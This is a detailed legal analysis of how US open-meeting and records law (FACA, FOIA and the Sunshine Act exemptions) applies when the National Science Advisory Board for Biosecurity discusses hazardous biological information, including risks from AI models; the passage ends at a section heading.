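# Open-Meeting Law and Information Hazards in Federal Biosecurity Advice

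## Background: the advisory committee law, the biosecurity board and information hazards

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 United States law, governs committees of outsiders that advise the executive branch. These committees must generally meet in public, open their records to inspection and have a fair balance of viewpoints among their members. One of them is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, or "the board"), a panel of scientists and other experts that advises the government on the safety and security of biological research, including research that someone could misuse to cause disease.

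Suppose the Health Secretary asks the board whether a particular AI model makes a particular biological harm easier to bring about. To give a useful answer, the members must specify the harm, which parts of the work the model helps with and how much, and where the developer's safeguards fail. Someone planning the harm would want the same information. Even a reassuring answer could help that person, because explaining why the model falls short also means describing what is still missing. Anyone can listen to an open meeting, but closing it would hide advice that may affect what companies release and what scientists study, and hidden advice was one of the things Congress passed the law to curb. FACA does allow a closed session, in which the government excludes the public from all or part of a meeting after a written determination. However, the grounds for closing must come from a fixed list,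 which does not include biological danger as such.

### Why Congress passed the Act

The first federal rules on advisory committees arose from antitrust concerns. In 1950 the Justice Department issued guidelines because such committees were bringing industry leaders together with the government's approval, according to *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case about FACA's scope. Agencies often ignored the guidelines. In 1957 Representative Dante Fascell sponsored a bill to give them legal force, which the House passed but the Senate did not. President Kennedy put similar rules into an executive order in 1962. A government employee with the power to adjourn had to attend every meeting, someone had to keep minutes, and a committee expired after two years unless a statute or the agency head provided otherwise.

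In 1970 a House subcommittee tried and failed to count the federal advisory committees. The House Committee on Government Operations estimated in its report on the House bill, *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972), that there were at least 2,600 and possibly 3,200 advisory and interagency committees. One agency had reported 383 advisory committees, then 420, then 511. Even the Executive Office of the President could not list all the bodies that advised the President. In an earlier report on the inquiry, published in December 1970, the Committee had urged Congress to define in law the purpose of advisory bodies and when agencies should use them. It estimated that the advisory bodies cost about $75 million a year. One of them, a national commission on urban problems, had spent $1.5 million, and the White House staff then refused to accept its final report.

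The two complaints were waste and hidden influence. The Committee's example of hidden influence was the Advisory Council on Federal Reports, which several national business organizations had set up at the request of the White House budget office. Council members met with officials to discuss a questionnaire for a proposed national inventory of industrial wastes. Only industry was represented, with nobody from conservation, clean-water or consumer groups. Industry therefore had a private say in how the government would ask about its waste. The Committee's remedy was balanced membership, open records and accurate minutes, so that no interest group could secretly use a committee for its own ends.

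The senators who worked on the law had a broader worry that, without public scrutiny, "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), quotes this phrase from the Senate committee's September 1972 report. The senators also wanted the public to be able to learn what advisory committees discussed and recommended, and what information they based their recommendations on.

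When the information behind the advice is dangerous, those two aims require different disclosures. An outsider can look for hidden influence by finding out who gave the advice, what interests they had and what they recommended, but needs the information itself to learn what the advice was based on. The aims still overlap, because a biased panel can hide behind evidence that no outsider can check. The House Committee expected some secrecy, and its bill excused a committee from announcing a meeting if the announcement would endanger national defense and foreign policy. FACA became law on October 6, 1972 and took effect the following January. In 1976, according to the ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide by the government's own advisers on administrative procedure, Congress gave advisory committees the same grounds for closing a meeting as it wrote into the Government in the Sunshine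 Act, its open-meeting law for federal agencies.

The Act defines an advisory committee broadly, as any board, panel, task force or similar group that a statute, the President or an agency establishes, or that the President or an agency "utilizes", to obtain advice for the executive branch (U.S. Code, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, 2024). The definition excludes groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates. The Act also exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. The word "utilizes" has caused the most argument. In the 1989 case, the Supreme Court called it "a woolly verb" and declined to apply FACA to a private bar association committee that rated possible judges for the Justice Department. The justices read the Act as aimed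 at specific problems, chiefly wasted money and biased proposals, and doubted that Congress meant to regulate every conversation between officials and a group with opinions. Even with these limits, Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them at the Department of Health and Human Services.

### The biosecurity board

The board grew out of the response to the anthrax letters of 2001. After the attacks, a committee of the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, looked for ways to reduce the threat of biological weapons without hindering ordinary science. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is better known as the Fink Report. The committee identified seven types of "experiments of concern", including work that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless. It wanted such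 experiments to be approved by local biosafety committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions. It relied more on scientists to govern themselves than on new regulation, and asked the Health Department to create an independent advisory board. According to a summary by the news site OODA Loop, the proposed name was the National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense, but the first charter, dated March 4, 2004, used "Biosecurity" instead.

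The board originally existed at the department's discretion. In 2006 Congress provided for it to advise, at the Secretary's request, on training for workers in maximum-containment laboratories and on how much of that laboratory capacity the country needs. In December 2022 Congress added the board itself to the Public Health Service Act, at 42 U.S.C. 283r. Under the section, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Secretary, acting through the Director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), "shall establish" the board. The Secretary therefore cannot lawfully abolish it, though the section sets no minimum number of meetings.

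FACA covers every advisory committee except to the extent that the law establishing the committee specifically provides otherwise, and section 283r makes no exception for the board. Congress could have exempted the board from the open-meeting rule, as it has exempted some other committees from part or all of FACA. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* section tells the board to consider both "national security concerns" and "transparency, and public availability of information" when it advises on dual-use research. The board therefore advises on the conflict between the two and also faces it in its own work.

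The board's two-year, renewable charter of April 2024, posted on NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, confirms that FACA governs the board. The board advises the Health Secretary, the NIH Director and other relevant departments and agencies. It has up to 25 voting members, who serve as special government employees, meaning outside experts whom the government appoints part-time and holds to federal ethics rules. Officials from departments such as Defense, Energy and State sit with them but do not vote. The yearly running cost given in the charter is $147,127, excluding staff, and staff support is a fifth of one person's time. The charter provides for about three meetings a year, as needed, but NIH lists 28 between June 2005 and November 2024, fewer than two a year.

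The board mostly produces policy advice, such as its March 2023 proposal for a new framework of biosecurity oversight. It has also reviewed particular pieces of research, most famously two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which it discussed in closed session in 2011 and 2012. In 2024 the government asked it to work on computational biology, including AI models.

Under FACA, committees only advise, and the responsible officials decide. Officials may accept all, part or none of the board's advice, and the board cannot stop an experiment, a publication or the release of a model. Its influence depends on whether its reasons convince people, including scientists and journal editors outside the government. This is a problem for the obvious compromise, in which the board publishes a conclusion but withholds its reasons.

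### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined much of the vocabulary for this problem. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the family will be home. The family's travel dates are not officially secret, and nearly everyone who hears them is harmless, but they are still a hazard if the burglar hears them.

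Bostrom distinguishes several forms of dangerous information, three of which matter for a public committee. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage a capable person to try to repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, so anyone who points to an especially potent one shortens the search. A panel of national experts may do this when it singles out one danger for discussion. Removing technical details from a document removes the data hazard but may leave the other two. An agenda item that names a model and a harm could create an attention hazard before the meeting begins.

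Silence may not always be safer. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogues possible harms but does not measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

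Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued for those benefits at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). She said that limits on influenza research are part of the reason scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows. She agreed that sharing findings only with people who have legitimate purposes would be ideal, but thought it extremely hard in practice.

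In biology the older term is "dual-use". The board's 2004 charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, applied it to research "with legitimate scientific purpose" that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Read literally, that covers much of microbiology. Government policy therefore uses a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture, the environment or security. The word "directly" narrows the category most. The category has outlasted particular policies. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy on such research to replace the 2012 one, but the government had rescinded the new policy by the time of the 2025 workshop.

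Information hazards can arise outside dual-use research of concern. For example, a test of how well a chatbot coaches a novice through laboratory work is not obviously life-science research, but a would-be attacker could use the results to choose a chatbot.

### AI-enabled biology

AI-enabled biology is the use of AI models to design, predict or plan work on biological systems. These models can be general or specialized. General models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and other material on a wide range of subjects. They can explain a paper, suggest an experiment or help work out why one failed. Specialized models, often called biological design tools, learn from biological data such as protein sequences and produce designs or predictions rather than advice. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology described a family of them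 at the 2025 workshop: one generates the shape of a new protein, another chooses the amino acids to build it from, and a third predicts the shape that a given sequence will take. Broadly, people worry that general models will help those who lack training, and that specialized models will let trained people design things they could not design before. The distinction is becoming less clear because a general model can operate a specialized one for the user.

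Stuart judged that AI helped more with generating ideas and designs than with building and testing them. A design on a computer is a hypothesis, and she thought it became a concern as a biological agent only when someone physically made it. She also thought that a shortage of good data kept the tools from doing the most complex tasks, and that the benefits outweighed the risks, although she wanted scientists to keep watch. She was assessing the tools of 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. The workshop's participants also discussed an "if-then" approach. For example, if a model could design a new pathogen with high fidelity, experts would review work before publication. Someone would have to decide whether a model had met that condition, and a finding that it had would itself be an information hazard.

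## What the law requires to be open

Most of FACA's openness duties are in one short section, 5 U.S.C. 1009. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, sets out the details in regulations at 41 CFR part 102-3. GSA rewrote these in 2024 and again in December 2025, so many descriptions of the rules, including some official ones, are out of date.

To see how the duties work, suppose NIH wants the board to meet on October 20. In the morning, the members will discuss a draft policy in open session. In the afternoon, in closed session, a scientist will show them slides about an unpublished experiment, and some of the details could help someone cause harm.

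### Calling and announcing the meeting

Section 1009 of the U.S. Code, *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), requires a federal employee to call each advisory committee meeting or approve it in advance, and to approve the agenda. This employee, the Designated Federal Officer, must attend and may adjourn the meeting whenever he or she thinks doing so is in the public interest.

NIH must then publish "timely notice" in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The statute does not set a number of days, but GSA's regulations currently require at least seven calendar days, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations. The notice for the October 20 meeting must therefore appear by October 13. The minimum used to be 15 days, and that figure still appears in the Congressional Research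 Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) and in the 2024 overview by Stuessy and Marchsteiner.

The notice must give the time, place and purpose of the meeting, a summary of the agenda or topics, instructions for sending comments, and a contact. It must also announce that the afternoon session is closed, give the reasons, and cite the specific Sunshine Act exemption. The public therefore normally learns about a closed session before it happens. Even the citation can be revealing, since a reader who sees exemption (1) will expect the session to involve classified information.

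The regulations do not specify how detailed the agenda summary must be. "Review of an unpublished manuscript" would reveal very little. Naming a pathogen and the property that the scientist had altered could create an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense. Officials can reduce that hazard by wording the summary more vaguely, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether NIH has a good reason to close the session.

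The statute makes one exception to the notice duty, when "the President determines otherwise for reasons of national security". Read literally, this would let the President dispense with notice altogether. The regulations mention the President only in connection with shortening the notice period, and the agency must then still publish a notice with the reasons. The head of an agency can also shorten the period in "exceptional circumstances", on the same condition. Neither NIH nor the Health Secretary can hold a board meeting without notice.

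GSA's regulations also say that agencies "should" post agendas and supporting materials online as soon as they are available, or when the members receive them. Because the regulations don't say "must", NIH could keep the afternoon's slides off the website without breaking this rule.

### The open morning and the closed afternoon

Anyone may attend the morning session, and section 1009 does not restrict attendance by identity or purpose. The room, physical or online, must hold a reasonable number of visitors. The Congressional Research Service points out that in-person meetings favor people who can travel, while virtual ones favor people with internet access and suitable equipment. The current regulations encourage virtual meetings to save money. But when a committee discusses sensitive subjects online, a careless remark can reach a very large audience at once.

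The public has a broader right to observe committee meetings than to participate in them. Anyone may file a written statement, but people may speak to the committee only if the agency's guidelines allow it. When GSA issued its 2001 regulations, it wrote that FACA "is not a public participation statute" (quoted in Stuessy and Marchsteiner) but a way to hold the executive branch accountable for how it uses committees.

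If a member began to describe a dangerous detail in an open session, the Designated Federal Officer could adjourn the meeting but could not send the public out and continue. Closing a session requires a written determination by the head of the agency, which under the regulations should come before the agency publishes the meeting notice.

For the afternoon, the determination lifts only the duties to open the meeting to the public (section 1009(a)(1)) and to let interested people attend, appear before the committee or file statements (section 1009(a)(3)). NIH must still give notice under paragraph (a)(2), keep minutes and make records available, and the Designated Federal Officer must still attend. Losing the right to file statements makes little difference, because the regulations let anyone send the committee a written statement at any time, whether or not it relates to a particular meeting.

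### The minutes of a closed session

Section 1009 requires detailed minutes of every meeting, and the regulations apply this to closed meetings too. The minutes must list the people present and give "a complete and accurate description of matters discussed and conclusions reached". They must also include copies of the reports the committee received, issued or approved. The regulations extend this to "other materials", which would normally cover a set of slides. The chair must certify that the minutes are accurate, and the Designated Federal Officer must ensure that this happens within 90 days, or by January 18 for this meeting.

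If the board's members discuss how someone could misuse an experiment, the law requires the government to keep a complete written account of what they discussed. NIH cannot lawfully leave the dangerous parts out of the minutes, so it has to find a legal reason to withhold them from the public.

NIH has more choice about recordings. The Sunshine Act requires the agencies it governs to keep a transcript or recording of most of their closed meetings, but FACA borrows only that law's grounds for closing meetings, so an advisory committee needs to keep only minutes. If NIH does make a transcript, people can request it, because section 1009(b) lists transcripts among the committee's records.

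### Requesting the slides

Suppose a journalist asks NIH in December for the afternoon's slides. Section 1009(b) covers documents "made available to or prepared for or by" the committee, including working papers, drafts and studies. The slides are covered even though a scientist outside the government made them. Collecting the paper copies at the end of the afternoon would not change this, because the members had already had access to them.

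A journalist would not need to file a FOIA request for most committee records. The regulations forbid agencies from requiring FOIA requests for records that are available under section 1009(b). In *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington held that agencies must make these records available by the day of the meeting whenever practicable, without waiting for a request. The court made an exception for material that the agency reasonably claims is exempt under FOIA, so a person has to request that material.

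The slides would be in this second group, and NIH would now have to justify withholding them, even if it had lawfully closed the session. Agencies close meetings under the Sunshine Act's ten exemptions but withhold records under FOIA's nine. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two lists overlap substantially but not completely. Both protect classified information, but the Sunshine Act's exemption (9)(B), which covers disclosures that would frustrate a proposed agency action, has no direct counterpart in FOIA. If NIH had closed the afternoon only under that exemption, it would need a different reason to withhold the slides.

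FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. NIH would therefore have to go through the slides one by one:

- It would normally release a title slide, a summary of published research or a list of questions for the board.
- It could withhold a slide with properly classified information.
- It could withhold a company's confidential business information if that met FOIA's own test.
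- It would have to release a slide that was dangerous but fitted none of the nine exemptions.

The last case matters most for biosecurity because FOIA has no general exemption for information that could help someone cause harm. NIH usually cannot limit a record to people it trusts, since requesters generally do not have to explain why they want it and the journalist could publish whatever NIH released.

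A closed session therefore keeps the public from hearing the conversation, but it does not determine whether the documents must be released. Each slide should be checked against FOIA's exemptions before the scientist presents it, since NIH cannot later remove slides from the committee's records just because they turn out to be hard to withhold. The same applies to any notes or drafts that staff prepare for the members.

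Section 1009 also keeps the records open to inspection until the committee ceases to exist, and the regulations require the agency to retain them until then. After that, federal records law governs what happens to them. Since Congress requires the board to exist, the slides could stay in its files for decades, and someone could request them again after the reasons for secrecy had lapsed.

### What the public learns about the afternoon

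In addition to reading the advance notice, the public can request the minutes and the written determination that closed the session, which must contain the agency's reasons. NIH may remove exempt passages from the minutes, but the names of those present and a general account of the conclusions will often be harmless to release. These would help an outsider look for hidden influence, but not check the evidence behind the advice.

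A committee that holds closed sessions must also issue a report at least once a year. Under section 1009(d), the report summarizes the committee's activities and covers related matters that "would be informative to the public", consistent with the policy behind FOIA's exemptions. The committee should explain as much as it can without disclosing exempt information. The regulations also require it to file copies of the report with the Library of Congress, subject to FOIA.

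The board could use this report to describe a sensitive review in general terms, including how many closed sessions took place, what kind of question the members considered and what they advised. But neither the statute nor the regulations set a minimum level of detail or assign anyone to compare the report with the minutes, so a committee could probably comply with a few uninformative sentences.

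### How the regulations changed

GSA's 2001 regulations, which lasted for more than two decades, included appendices that answered common questions. One answer, which FindLaw reproduces, let an agency announce several meetings in one notice, but not so far ahead that the public would lose track of the schedule. It also advised agencies to consult their lawyers if the notice included closed meetings.

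In November 2023 GSA proposed to remove the appendices and put this kind of guidance on its website, where it would be easier to update. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2023), also encouraged agencies to announce meetings online as well as in the Federal Register. GSA published the final rule on April 18, 2024, and it took effect the following month.

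This version lasted about a year and a half. On April 16, 2025, GSA (2025) gave notice that it would revise the rule to match three of the new administration's executive orders, two of them on deregulation. The notice described GSA's aims but contained no draft text. The revision came out and took effect on December 16, 2025, as part of a much larger rule that also covered subjects such as government aircraft, vehicles and mail. GSA explained in *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) that it was removing provisions that no statute required.

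A month later GSA took the unusual step of approving the rule again. The agency's acting head had approved the December rule, but a lower-ranking official, Larry Allen, had issued it. To guard against legal challenges, the new Administrator, Edward Forst, signed a ratification "out of an abundance of caution" on January 14, 2026, with effect from the rule's original date (GSA, *Updating the FMR To Align With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities*, 2026). GSA did not concede that the rule would have been invalid without the ratification.

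The table shows the changes to meetings and records side by side. The 2024 column draws on the Code of Federal Regulations' *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?* (2024) and MuckRock's *FPL Assistance + OGIS Mediation + Violation of FACA* (2024), an email in which a member of the public quoted parts of the new rule to the National Archives.

| Subject | April 2024 text | Current text |
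|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 15 calendar days | 7 calendar days |
| Who may shorten the notice | The agency, in exceptional circumstances "such as a national emergency or natural disaster" | The President, for national security, or the head of the agency, in exceptional circumstances |
| Requests for accommodation | Under the Rehabilitation Act, on disability, and Executive Order 13166, on limited English | Under the Rehabilitation Act only |
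| Public participation | A general principle that agencies should allow "reasonable participation", including accessibility | No such principle, although the specific rules on attendance and statements remain |
| Contents of minutes | People present, matters discussed, resolutions and copies of materials | The same |
| Access to records | Agencies may not make people use FOIA procedures | The same, for records available under section 1009(b) |

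The shorter notice period is the most important of these changes. Outside scientists now have as little as a week to learn of an open meeting, read the materials and send comments, so the board could receive fewer well-prepared objections on technical subjects. The shorter period also lets the government convene the board more quickly, which would help if a question about a new experiment were urgent.

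The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) provided for an agency's general counsel to review requests to close meetings, and for about 30 days of lead time. The current text drops both provisions and requires only that the head of the agency have enough time to decide before the notice appears. A careful agency would still ask its lawyers to review a request.

The changes gave agencies no new grounds for secrecy, because only the statute can set them. NIH's main duties for the board's closed afternoon session are the same as under the 2024 rule. It must announce the session, keep full minutes and answer requests for the slides.

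### What courts can order

Someone who thinks NIH has broken these rules can go to court, but the available remedies depend on which law the person uses. They are clearest under FOIA, which lets a federal judge order an agency to hand over records it has improperly withheld. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and the judge can examine the documents in private. If the journalist sued for the slides and NIH could not show that an exemption covered a dangerous one, the judge could order its release despite the danger.

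FACA does not set out remedies of its own, and GSA's regulations state that they create no right enforceable against the government. The 2024 version had the same disclaimer (Code of Federal Regulations, *What does this part cover and how does it apply?*, 2024). A person who complained of only five days' notice would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the notice was not "timely" under the statute than relying on the seven-day rule alone.

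The courts have nevertheless heard many FACA cases. In *Public Citizen* (1989), the Supreme Court decided that being refused access to a committee's meetings and records was enough of an injury to let the plaintiffs sue, but they lost because FACA did not cover the committee. In *Judicial Watch v. National Energy Policy Development Group* (2002), a federal trial court in Washington held that FACA itself gives private parties no right to sue. Plaintiffs can instead try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency actions, or ask for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to carry out a clear legal duty.

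If plaintiffs succeed, a judge may declare that the agency broke the law, or order it to release records or open future meetings. A judge cannot open a meeting that has already taken place, so plaintiffs have sometimes asked for a stronger order that forbids the agency to use the committee's advice. In *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition v. Department of the Interior* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld such an order against the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had assembled scientists to report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, without following FACA. The judges thought a milder remedy would give agencies too little reason to obey the law in future.

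Other judges have been more reluctant to bar agencies from using advice. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Pena* (1998), the appeals court in Washington set aside an order that had stopped the Energy Department from using a National Academy of Sciences report on its fusion research. The court treated such a ban as a last resort. The risk for the board is real but hard to predict. If NIH closed a session unlawfully, a court might only require it to release the records that FOIA does not protect. At worst, the court could bar officials from using the board's advice on a dangerous experiment, and they would have to start again with a properly run meeting.

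## How a meeting is closed and on what grounds

Before NIH can close the meeting on the afternoon of October 20, an official has to choose an exemption, and the head of the agency has to agree in writing that it applies. The paperwork is fairly light, but finding an exemption that fits is harder because the Sunshine Act protects only particular kinds of secrets, and the details of a dangerous experiment may not be among them.

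### From the request to the determination

The Designated Federal Officer starts the process by sending the head of the agency a request that cites one or more specific exemptions. The eCFR text sets no fixed deadline, but the agency head must have time to decide before the meeting notice appears. For a meeting on October 20, it would be sensible to send the request in September. The regulations give the board's members no formal say in the decision.

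Agency lawyers used to review the request next, until the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped that step in December 2025. Under the rule as it stood in January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *How are advisory committee meetings closed to the public?* (2025), the general counsel "should review all requests to close meetings", so legal review had survived the 2024 rewrite, though the wording was more a recommendation than a command. GSA could still recommend legal review informally, since in the preamble to the December 2025 rule, *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), it promised to move some of the deleted material into guidance "where helpful".

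An agency can also impose legal review on itself. *Procedures for closing an NRC advisory committee meeting* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires advisory committees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, to send closure requests to the Commission's general counsel. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still carried the rule in May 2025. The Health Department could adopt a similar rule without waiting for GSA or Congress.

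If the agency head agrees with the request, the agency issues a written determination with its reasons. The statute gives this power to the President or "the head of the agency to which the advisory committee reports". But the regulations define an agency head to include a "designated delegate", so the Health Secretary need not sign personally. Delegation saves time, though it may let an official who works closely with the committee and wants its advice make the decision.

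The agency head may keep a meeting open even when a Sunshine Act exemption applies, because the exemptions permit closure without requiring it. The list of exemptions opens with an exception for cases where the agency finds that "the public interest requires otherwise". An outsider who asked a judge to overrule the agency's choice would probably fail. ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, another of the government advisers' guides, cites a 1986 appeals court ruling that judges cannot review an agency's view that the public interest does not require an open meeting. A journalist could argue that NIH had picked an exemption that did not apply, but not that NIH should have opened a session it was entitled to close.

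As the last step, NIH must give a copy of the determination to anyone who asks, and the official who manages the agency's advisory committees must keep it on file. The regulations do not require NIH to post it online. They also make no exception for determinations whose reasons are themselves sensitive, so whoever drafts one has to explain the closure without describing the danger. For example, "The session will cover unpublished methods that meet exemption (3)" would be safe to release, but a paragraph on what the methods could do might not be.

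### The Sunshine Act procedures that FACA leaves out

The Sunshine Act was written for a different kind of body. It covers about 50 agencies that a group of presidential appointees runs, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and these agencies have to do much more than NIH to close a meeting. The United States Code's *Government Organization and Employees* sets out the steps:

- A majority of the agency's entire membership must vote to close the meeting, and the agency must record each member's vote.
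- Within a day, the agency must publish the vote, a full written explanation, and a list of the people it expects to attend, with their affiliations.
- The agency's chief lawyer must publicly certify that the meeting may be closed.
- For most closed meetings, the agency must keep a complete transcript or recording.

The voting, certification and transcript rules do not apply to the board, because they are in subsections (d) and (f) of the Sunshine Act and FACA refers only to subsection (c), which contains the exemptions. In its 2022 overview of FACA meetings, the Congressional Research Service describes the Sunshine Act's vote in a passage on closing committee meetings, without mentioning that FACA does not adopt it.

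A board member who objects to secrecy therefore cannot force a vote on it. The public does not learn in advance who will attend, and no lawyer has to certify the closure. The lack of a transcript helps biosecurity by leaving NIH with one less dangerous document to protect, but it also makes the closure harder to check. A judge reviewing whether the members had kept to the exempt subject would have only the minutes as a record.

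### Classified information, statutory secrets and trade secrets

Whichever exemption NIH cites, it must show that an open session would be "likely to" disclose something the exemption covers. In the leading case, *Common Cause, et al. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, et al* (1982), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit interpreted this to mean that exempt matters must be more likely than not to come up. The court also held that courts must read the exemptions narrowly, and that an agency may close only the part of a meeting to which an exemption applies. The agency should group exempt material together on the agenda, and may close the whole meeting only if separating that material from the rest would make a coherent discussion impossible.

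Exemption (1) covers matters that are "specifically authorized under criteria established by an Executive order to be kept secret" for the sake of national defense or foreign policy and are "in fact properly classified" under that order. Someone with the authority to classify the scientist's slides must therefore have done so, and done so correctly. NIH's belief that the slides would harm national security is not enough, even if the government could classify them. If they have been properly classified, exemption (1) is the most secure ground for closing the afternoon session, although everyone in the room would then need permission to see classified information.

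Exemption (3) covers matters "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute". The statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set "particular criteria for withholding", or name "particular types of matters". FOIA itself does not qualify. In *Common Cause*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that a 1921 budget law implied secrecy, but the court rejected the argument because the law never mentioned confidentiality. The court also cited a Senate report that excluded statutes allowing an agency to withhold material on general grounds such as the public interest. A law that only required NIH to promote biosecurity would therefore not qualify.

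A statute that requires an agency to withhold information can make closing a meeting straightforward. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the same appeals court allowed a nuclear safety agency to close discussions of its draft recommendations because its founding statute required it to withhold recommendations until the Energy Secretary or the President had received them. The agency could close only the parts of a meeting where it was likely to discuss recommendations, and had to release a record of everything else. Congress could write a comparable clause for the biosecurity board, whose statute makes no exception to FACA. Without one, exemption (3) applies only if another law protects the particular biological information being presented.

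Exemption (4) covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that the government has "obtained from a person" and that is "privileged or confidential". A company counts as a person, so if a biotechnology firm showed the board an unreleased product, NIH could probably close that part of the session. FOIA has an almost identical exemption. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential under it at least when the owner keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A court might well apply the same test to a meeting, although the court in *Common Cause* left open whether the exemptions the two laws share always mean the same thing.

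Exemption (4) does not cover dangerous material that the government produces itself, such as the results of its own laboratory tests, because the government did not obtain it from anyone. Much academic research also falls outside the exemption. In *Washington Research Project v. HEW* (1974), a FOIA case, the appeals court in Washington held that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not a trade secret or commercial information. If the scientist on October 20 works at a university and has no plans to sell anything, the slides could be far more dangerous than a company's product data and have less protection.

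### Frustrating a proposed agency action

Exemption (9)(B) is the most flexible of the four and the easiest to misuse. It applies when the "premature disclosure" of information would probably "significantly frustrate implementation" of an action the agency proposes. The exemption does not mention classification, commerce or other statutes, so it might seem broad enough to cover almost any sensitive discussion.

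Congress barred an agency from using exemption (9)(B) if it has already disclosed "the content or nature of its proposed action" to the public, or if the law requires it to disclose the proposal on its own initiative before taking final action. The second limit probably rules out closing a session on most draft regulations, since agencies normally have to publish those for comment. It would not stop NIH from closing a session about a decision on a single grant, if the other requirements were met.

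*Common Cause* narrowed the exemption much further. In 1980 and 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed several meetings on its budget request. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, sued after the Commission turned its representative away from one of them. The Commission argued that an open meeting would reveal its priorities and fallback positions to the President's budget office, making its budget easier to cut, and that the lack of money would "frustrate" its programs.

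The judges thought the wording of exemption (9)(B) was unclear, so they looked at the examples in the congressional reports. There were four:

- If word got out that an agency might ban exports of some product, traders could ship it all abroad before the ban began.
- If an agency revealed too early that it was considering a merger, the companies might fail to reach agreement.
- If an agency revealed its strategy for bargaining with its employees, it might be unable to reach a deal with them.
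- If landowners knew what terms an agency would accept for their property, they could raise the price or refuse to sell.

In each example, people outside the government would learn of a plan and respond in a way that damaged the government's financial or regulatory interests. The agency also had final responsibility for the action. The court made these features the test for exemption (9)(B), and the budget meetings failed it. The people who might respond to the Commission's plans were the President and the budget office, both part of the government. The Commission had also described its budget request as "formal advice to the President". The judges thought that if Congress had wanted to protect advice, it would not have written "implementation of a proposed agency action".

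The court also considered how serious the frustration must be. The House report on the Sunshine Act had referred to a "considerable adverse effect", and both congressional committees had suggested weighing the harm against the public's interest in an open meeting. Losing some leverage in a budget negotiation did not meet this standard. The judges read the transcripts of the two 1981 meetings still in dispute and ordered the Commission to release them in full. While Congress was drafting the law, the Commission itself had warned a House subcommittee that using this exemption for budget discussions "would require language-stretching most courts might find uncomfortable".

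This reasoning is hard to apply to an advisory committee, which only gives advice. A recommendation from the board is not an agency action, so NIH would have to identify an action that it or the Health Department proposed to take. Whether NIH could close the meeting on the afternoon of October 20 may depend on why it wants the board's opinion.

Suppose NIH funds the scientist and is considering a grant condition that would keep certain methods out of the published paper. If the board discussed those methods in public, people could copy them down, and the condition would be useless before NIH imposed it. This is close to the export example because NIH would be responsible for the action and outsiders could defeat it by responding to what they heard. A judge would still have to accept that preventing misuse is one of the government's "regulatory interests", which seems reasonable but goes beyond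 the four examples.

If NIH has no plan and only wants to know how dangerous the experiment is, the slides and the danger are the same, but there is no proposed action for disclosure to frustrate. An official could invent a vague one, such as "possible changes to NIH policy", but *Common Cause* gives a judge good reason to reject it. A plan to ask a journal to leave out some details falls in between, because NIH would make the request but the journal would decide whether to comply. This difficulty has come up in practice, since the board relied on exemption (9)(B) when it reviewed the H5N1 papers.

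Exemption (9)(B) also covers only "premature" disclosure, so it protects a plan only until the agency carries it out or announces it. In the export example, the plan no longer needs to be secret once the ban is in force. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous remains dangerous after NIH has decided what to do about it. If the board wanted to discuss the experiment again a year later, NIH would need a new proposed action or a different exemption to close the meeting.

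### Why candor is not a ground

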